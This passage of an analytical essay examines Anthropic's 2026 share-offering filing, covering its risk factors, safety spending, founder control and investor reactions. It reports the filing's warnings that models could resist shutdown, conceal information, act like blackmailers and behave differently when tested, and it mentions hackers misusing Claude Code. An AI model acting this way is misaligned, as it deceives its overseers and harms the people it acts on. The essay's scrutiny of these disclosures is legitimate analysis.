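Anthropic's self-imposed delay, if it was real, gave rivals six weeks to catch up, the reverse of what the cartel theory predicts. Two positions in the November essay also count against the theory. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance with it to shield companies from lawsuits. A company mainly seeking protection would ask for a single national standard and immunity for anyone who met it. The columnist adds that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, and that companies do not usually capture a government that is punishing them. This evidence would be more convincing if Anthropic held to the essay's positions while Congress was voting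 on a bill.

David Sacks, who had earlier accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, argues that the leading labs can slow down without anyone's permission, and that the threat of lawsuits already makes them pay for AI that misbehaves. Anthropic's delay confirms that a lab can act alone, but the slowdown game shows why it may need assurance that the others will slow down too before it does much more. Lawsuits are also a weak defense against the worst accidents, because they come after the harm and no company could pay for a catastrophe. The agents in July attacked a company that was not OpenAI's customer in the test, so no customer could have prevented the damage by switching to another provider.

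Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Mowshowitz, repeating a request from Alexander, wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Such a pause would remove his fear that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, but not his other reasons for rejecting a pause, which are AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely. His answer would show whether he is racing because he doubts that the others would stop, or whether even perfect inspection would only persuade him to go more slowly.

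## What Anthropic and SpaceX told investors about the dangers

Between Amodei's two essays, Anthropic had to describe the dangers of AI to prospective shareholders. On October 26, 2026, it published the registration statement for its share offering, a Securities and Exchange Commission filing called an S-1. Most of an S-1 is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances and its owners. If a prospectus misleads investors about something important, buyers can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sold the shares. Executives take a much smaller legal risk when they exaggerate in an essay.

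The website The State of AI argues that the filing therefore deserves more weight than Anthropic's earlier talk of existential risk, which did the company little harm and helped it stand out. This is true of facts such as revenue, contracts and voting rights, but less clearly true of warnings, because a company can get into trouble for warning too little and hardly ever for warning too much.

### Why prospectuses list so many risks

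The risk factors section of a prospectus lists what could hurt the investment. US law requires it, and Wang (2026) notes in a report on SpaceX's filing that it also protects a company from later lawsuits. Shareholders who lose money cannot easily complain about a danger the company described to them.

Suppose a company's lawyers see a 1% chance that an accident will happen and investors will sue and win $2 billion because nobody had warned them. Leaving out the warning has an expected cost of $20 million, and including it takes only a paragraph, so the lawyers will include it whatever the chief executive believes. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, confirmed in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common.

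A warning that AI could threaten humanity is much less common. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* cites a Reuters finding that few companies, if any, had ever suggested that their product could lead to human extinction. Anthropic's lawyers still had little choice about including one. Amodei had warned the public for years, and if the prospectus had omitted a danger that the company's leaders describe, shareholders could have quoted those leaders in court. The warning therefore adds little evidence that the leaders believe it.

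Statements about past events are more informative. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook for describing the misuse of users' data as something that could happen when it already had. A company therefore has a legal reason to admit to real incidents. Anthropic's filing describes how Chinese state-sponsored hackers used the company's Claude Code tool against about 30 targets in 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

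### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic gave 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing to risk factors. It warned that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or let it operate with great autonomy. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that the company acknowledged that its own staff, as well as outsiders, had raised such concerns.

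Risk factors describe threats to the investment, so they present even a disaster as a business problem. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that an accident at another lab could bring a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business."

Anthropic also warned that its models could try to "resist shutdown", conceal information and act in ways "resembling blackmail". It presented this as a concern about more advanced systems, not a description of how Claude behaves now. It stated more directly that a model may recognize that someone is testing it and behave differently, which "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Some abilities may appear only after release. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026)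 connects this with the company's plan to win business clients through individual users. AI systems that build their successors may also pass on flaws that people find difficult to detect.

These admissions are better evidence of candor than the sentence about humanity because they are specific and, like Hubinger's warning, weaken the claim that a company can be trusted with a powerful product. However, lawyers may have insisted on them.

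Anthropic also told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Shareholders can lose only what they invested. If an accident did $5 trillion of damage and Anthropic was worth $1.4 trillion, selling the entire company would leave victims or governments to bear the other $3.6 trillion, which a section written for shareholders leaves out.

In a draft that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic gave no total for the cost of its safety work. It called the work "resource-intensive", said its returns were unclear, and said safety had to compete with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds. Elsewhere that month, Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power used for its AI research in a sample week in July went to safety.

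The 6% figure excludes the processors that serve customers. If research used half of Anthropic's computing power, safety would have received 3% of the total. The figure also excludes salaries, and some safety work needs few processors. One week is too short to show a trend. Still, 6% is hard to reconcile with treating safety and capability as equal priorities, unless safety researchers already had all the computing power they could use.

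### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which has owned Musk's xAI since February 2026, listed its shares in June. Risk factors took up about 38 of the 277 pages in its filing, or 14%, compared with 28% in Anthropic's. Moneywise found that Musk was one of the main themes of SpaceX's risk factors, partly because he does not work for the company full time.

The AI risks that journalists highlighted were mostly legal. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) mentions laws in Europe, California and New York, as well as the "Spicy Mode" of xAI's chatbot, Grok, which can produce explicit content. Satter, Wang and Dastin report that SpaceX warned it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive images made with xAI's tools. Musk had warned in court that spring that AI could lead to extinction.

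SpaceX's prospectus shows that a leader's public fears need not dominate what the company tells investors. If talk of catastrophe reliably attracted investors, SpaceX had a good opportunity to use it. The comparison with Anthropic is imperfect because SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so AI accounts for a smaller share of its risks.

In its filing, SpaceX was also more pessimistic than Musk about data centers in space. Musk had promoted them, but the company told investors that they relied on unproven technology and might never make money, as Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reports. Lawyers have reason to tone down an executive's promises, since investors may sue over them.

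OpenAI filed confidentially in June, so the public cannot compare its risk factors with those of Anthropic and SpaceX. Altman said in September that the company would not list in 2026 because of safety concerns, and that even a 10% risk of extinction by the end of the decade was unacceptable. Postponing a share sale can be expensive, so the delay looks like a sign that the concern is sincere. But chip stocks had fallen 29% in five weeks that summer and interest rates were rising, so OpenAI might have waited for better conditions anyway.

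### The founders' shares and the computing bills

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each and raised about $81.3 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* (2026). Each of its seven founders held 241 million to 245 million shares at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. These numbers include some stock options and, for Amodei, shares he can vote but may not own. At the offering price, each holding was worth about $20 billion. Amodei's pay for 2025 was nearly $18 million, less than a thousandth of that.

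In the filing, the founders repeated their pledge to give 80% of their Anthropic shares to charity (The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*). If they keep it, each will have about $4 billion left at the offering price. A 10% fall in the shares would then cost a founder $400 million and the charities $1.6 billion, so a founder who wants to fund good causes still has a reason to want a high share price. A high price would also benefit the public benefit fund to which Anthropic plans to commit 5% of its shares, worth roughly $68 billion at the offering price.

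The company's future bills put more direct pressure on its decisions. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) puts its commitments for chips and data centers at roughly $500 billion, including:

| Supplier | Commitment |
|---|---|
| SpaceX's AI unit | up to $120.5 billion |
| Google | $114.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion |

Other totals are higher, depending on which contracts people count and which version of the filing they use. In a close reading of the filing on his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz put the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic owes much of this money whether or not it uses the processors.

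If Anthropic had to pay the $500 billion evenly over ten years, it would pay $50 billion a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, so nearly three-quarters of its revenue would go to these suppliers. With Mowshowitz's total, it would pay $80 billion a year, more than all its revenue. The real payments are less even, since the SpaceX agreements alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, and they end in 2029.

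A long delay could drive away Anthropic's customers, many of whom can stop paying at any time, while its bills remained. The bills do not by themselves make a delay more expensive, because Anthropic must pay them either way. The company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the offering. It can afford to lose a few months of sales, but it could not easily survive several years without growth.

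Anthropic also told investors that customers' use of its products depends on new models, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and Claude Sonnet 5.5 six days after that. These releases broke no promise, but they show how difficult a real slowdown would be for the business.

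Musk also had mixed incentives when he endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Anthropic is both a competitor and a customer of his company, which expects to receive up to $120.5 billion from it under a deal described in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

### Who could put safety before profit

As a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its directors may therefore give up profit for safety, but they do not have to in any particular case, and members of the public cannot sue if the directors choose profit.

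Anthropic's shareholders cannot force the directors to choose profit either. The founders own only about a tenth of the company, but they jointly control a single "Class F" share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, which leaves everyone who buys ordinary shares in a permanent minority. Any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the Class F votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Musk was due to have even more control over SpaceX, with about 82.4% of the votes after the offering, according to the company's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

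The Long-Term Benefit Trust now elects four of the seven directors. The founders' vote decides the other three seats, two of which belong to Dario and Daniela Amodei. So if the founders wanted to release a dangerous model, the directors chosen by the trust could outvote them. If those directors gave in, the trust could replace them.

Anthropic's founders can overrule the trust if they have the employees' support, according to Mowshowitz's account on thezvi. Employees get special voting shares almost entirely in proportion to the Anthropic stock they have pledged to charity. Those who have pledged more therefore have more say, but their charities also gain from a higher share price. The Los Angeles Times columnist thought it unclear what would happen if the trustees concluded that the founders were no longer devoted to safety. In 2023, OpenAI's staff backed Altman after the board fired him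 and helped to reverse the decision.

The trustees would also need to recognize the danger in time. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists two members of the board's safety and risk committee: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has experience with products that regulators must approve before sale, but neither member is an AI researcher.

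International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' special share disappears. The trust would still elect most of the board.

Anthropic's structure is much better at protecting cautious founders from impatient shareholders than at protecting the public if the founders are not cautious. Its risk factors also warned buyers that the structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", so shareholders will find it hard to complain if the company gives up revenue for safety. Lenders and cloud companies are in a stronger position than shareholders because they have contracts, and the founders cannot vote to cancel the company's debts.

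### The prospectus and the essays

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they got through their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. In September he wrote that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within a year. Anthropic's prospectus describes similar dangers in much less dramatic language. Mowshowitz complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem, and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

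Other readers did not find it flat at all. The Nation's *The Gospel According to Anthropic* describes a tone that swings between reverence and "Calvinist-sounding omens of doom". The writer doubts that language models are intelligent at all, while Mowshowitz takes the possibility of extinction very seriously, so they were bound to disagree about how much alarm is warranted.

The reverence comes mainly from the parts that sell the company. Anthropic predicted that AI would transform the economy more than industrialization, electricity, semiconductors and the internet did. In their letter to shareholders, the founders wrote that they started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its risks. That warning helps sell shares because it presents Anthropic as the right company to trust with the technology. It supports the marketing explanation more than anything in the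 93 pages of risk factors does.

The prospectus was more cautious about commitments than the essays were. Mowshowitz read it as promising to admit embedded evaluators but saying that other measures to slow AI had to apply to the whole industry. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve recursive self-improvement. That supports part of Tegmark's accusation that the company warned the public about a process while offering it to investors as an advantage. In his November essay, Amodei asked for legal limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic wants everyone to stop but intends to win if they don't. In the slowdown game, a frightened but distrustful lab should behave this way. Anthropic later went further than the position Mowshowitz found in the filing when it decided to delay a pretraining run without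 its rivals.

Anthropic also appears to contradict itself on regulation. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding duties to test models and publish the results, and opposed overriding state laws unless a federal law was at least as strong. Its prospectus listed new rules among the things that could hurt its business. A company can support a rule and still expect it to be expensive. If Anthropic expects new rules to hurt its business, its support for them is stronger evidence of sincerity than critics who suspect regulatory capture allow. But nearly every company lists regulation as a risk, so the passage is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders expect.

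### How investors reacted

Investors bought $81.3 billion of shares despite the 93 pages of warnings. They might have paid more without the warnings, or they might have learned nothing new from them, since newspapers had reported on the draft a month earlier. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research said the more immediate question for investors was whether misbehaving models would stop the company from growing.

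Investors seemed to have a similar concern when they responded to Amodei's September essay. Companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology and other nonfinancial companies, lost more than $600 billion in value on September 14 and 15. Traders worried that slower development would mean less spending on chips. Prices recovered after Amodei and Altman said their companies would not invest less, although this did not change the danger Amodei had described. Excitement about Meta's new AI agent also helped.

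Share prices are especially bad at measuring fear of extinction, because an investor who expects the end of the world has no particular reason to sell Anthropic and buy something else. Suppose she believes there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a year. Anthropic shares and government bonds would both be worthless to her if that happened, so the expected value of each falls by 10% and her choice between them stays the same. Mowshowitz makes this point about Anthropic's own bonds and shares. Share prices can still reflect the risk of lawsuits, new laws or smaller accidents.

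The 15.9% rise on November 30, when Amodei announced the delay, is also hard to interpret. The shares had opened at $111.50 on November 19 and fallen as low as $73.85 on November 25. On December 3 they closed at $121.04, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). The offering included only about 6% of the company's shares, so a moderate change in demand could move the price sharply.

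Some of the buyers on November 30 may have been index funds, which must hold the shares in an index whatever their managers think of a company, or traders who expected those funds to buy. Nasdaq's rules let a large new company join the Nasdaq 100 after 15 trading days, so traders could anticipate the purchases. On December 1, JPMorgan estimated that index funds would need about $12.7 billion of Anthropic shares. On December 3, Nasdaq confirmed that Anthropic would join the index on December 21, and the share price rose 8.3% that day without any news about safety.

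Investors may also have welcomed the delay because they thought it made an accident or a harsh new law less likely, or they may have considered six weeks too short to matter. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need several unexpected delays and similar companies whose share prices they could compare on the same days. By early December, Anthropic had announced one such delay since listing, and Reuters described Anthropic as the first listed company focused entirely on AI.
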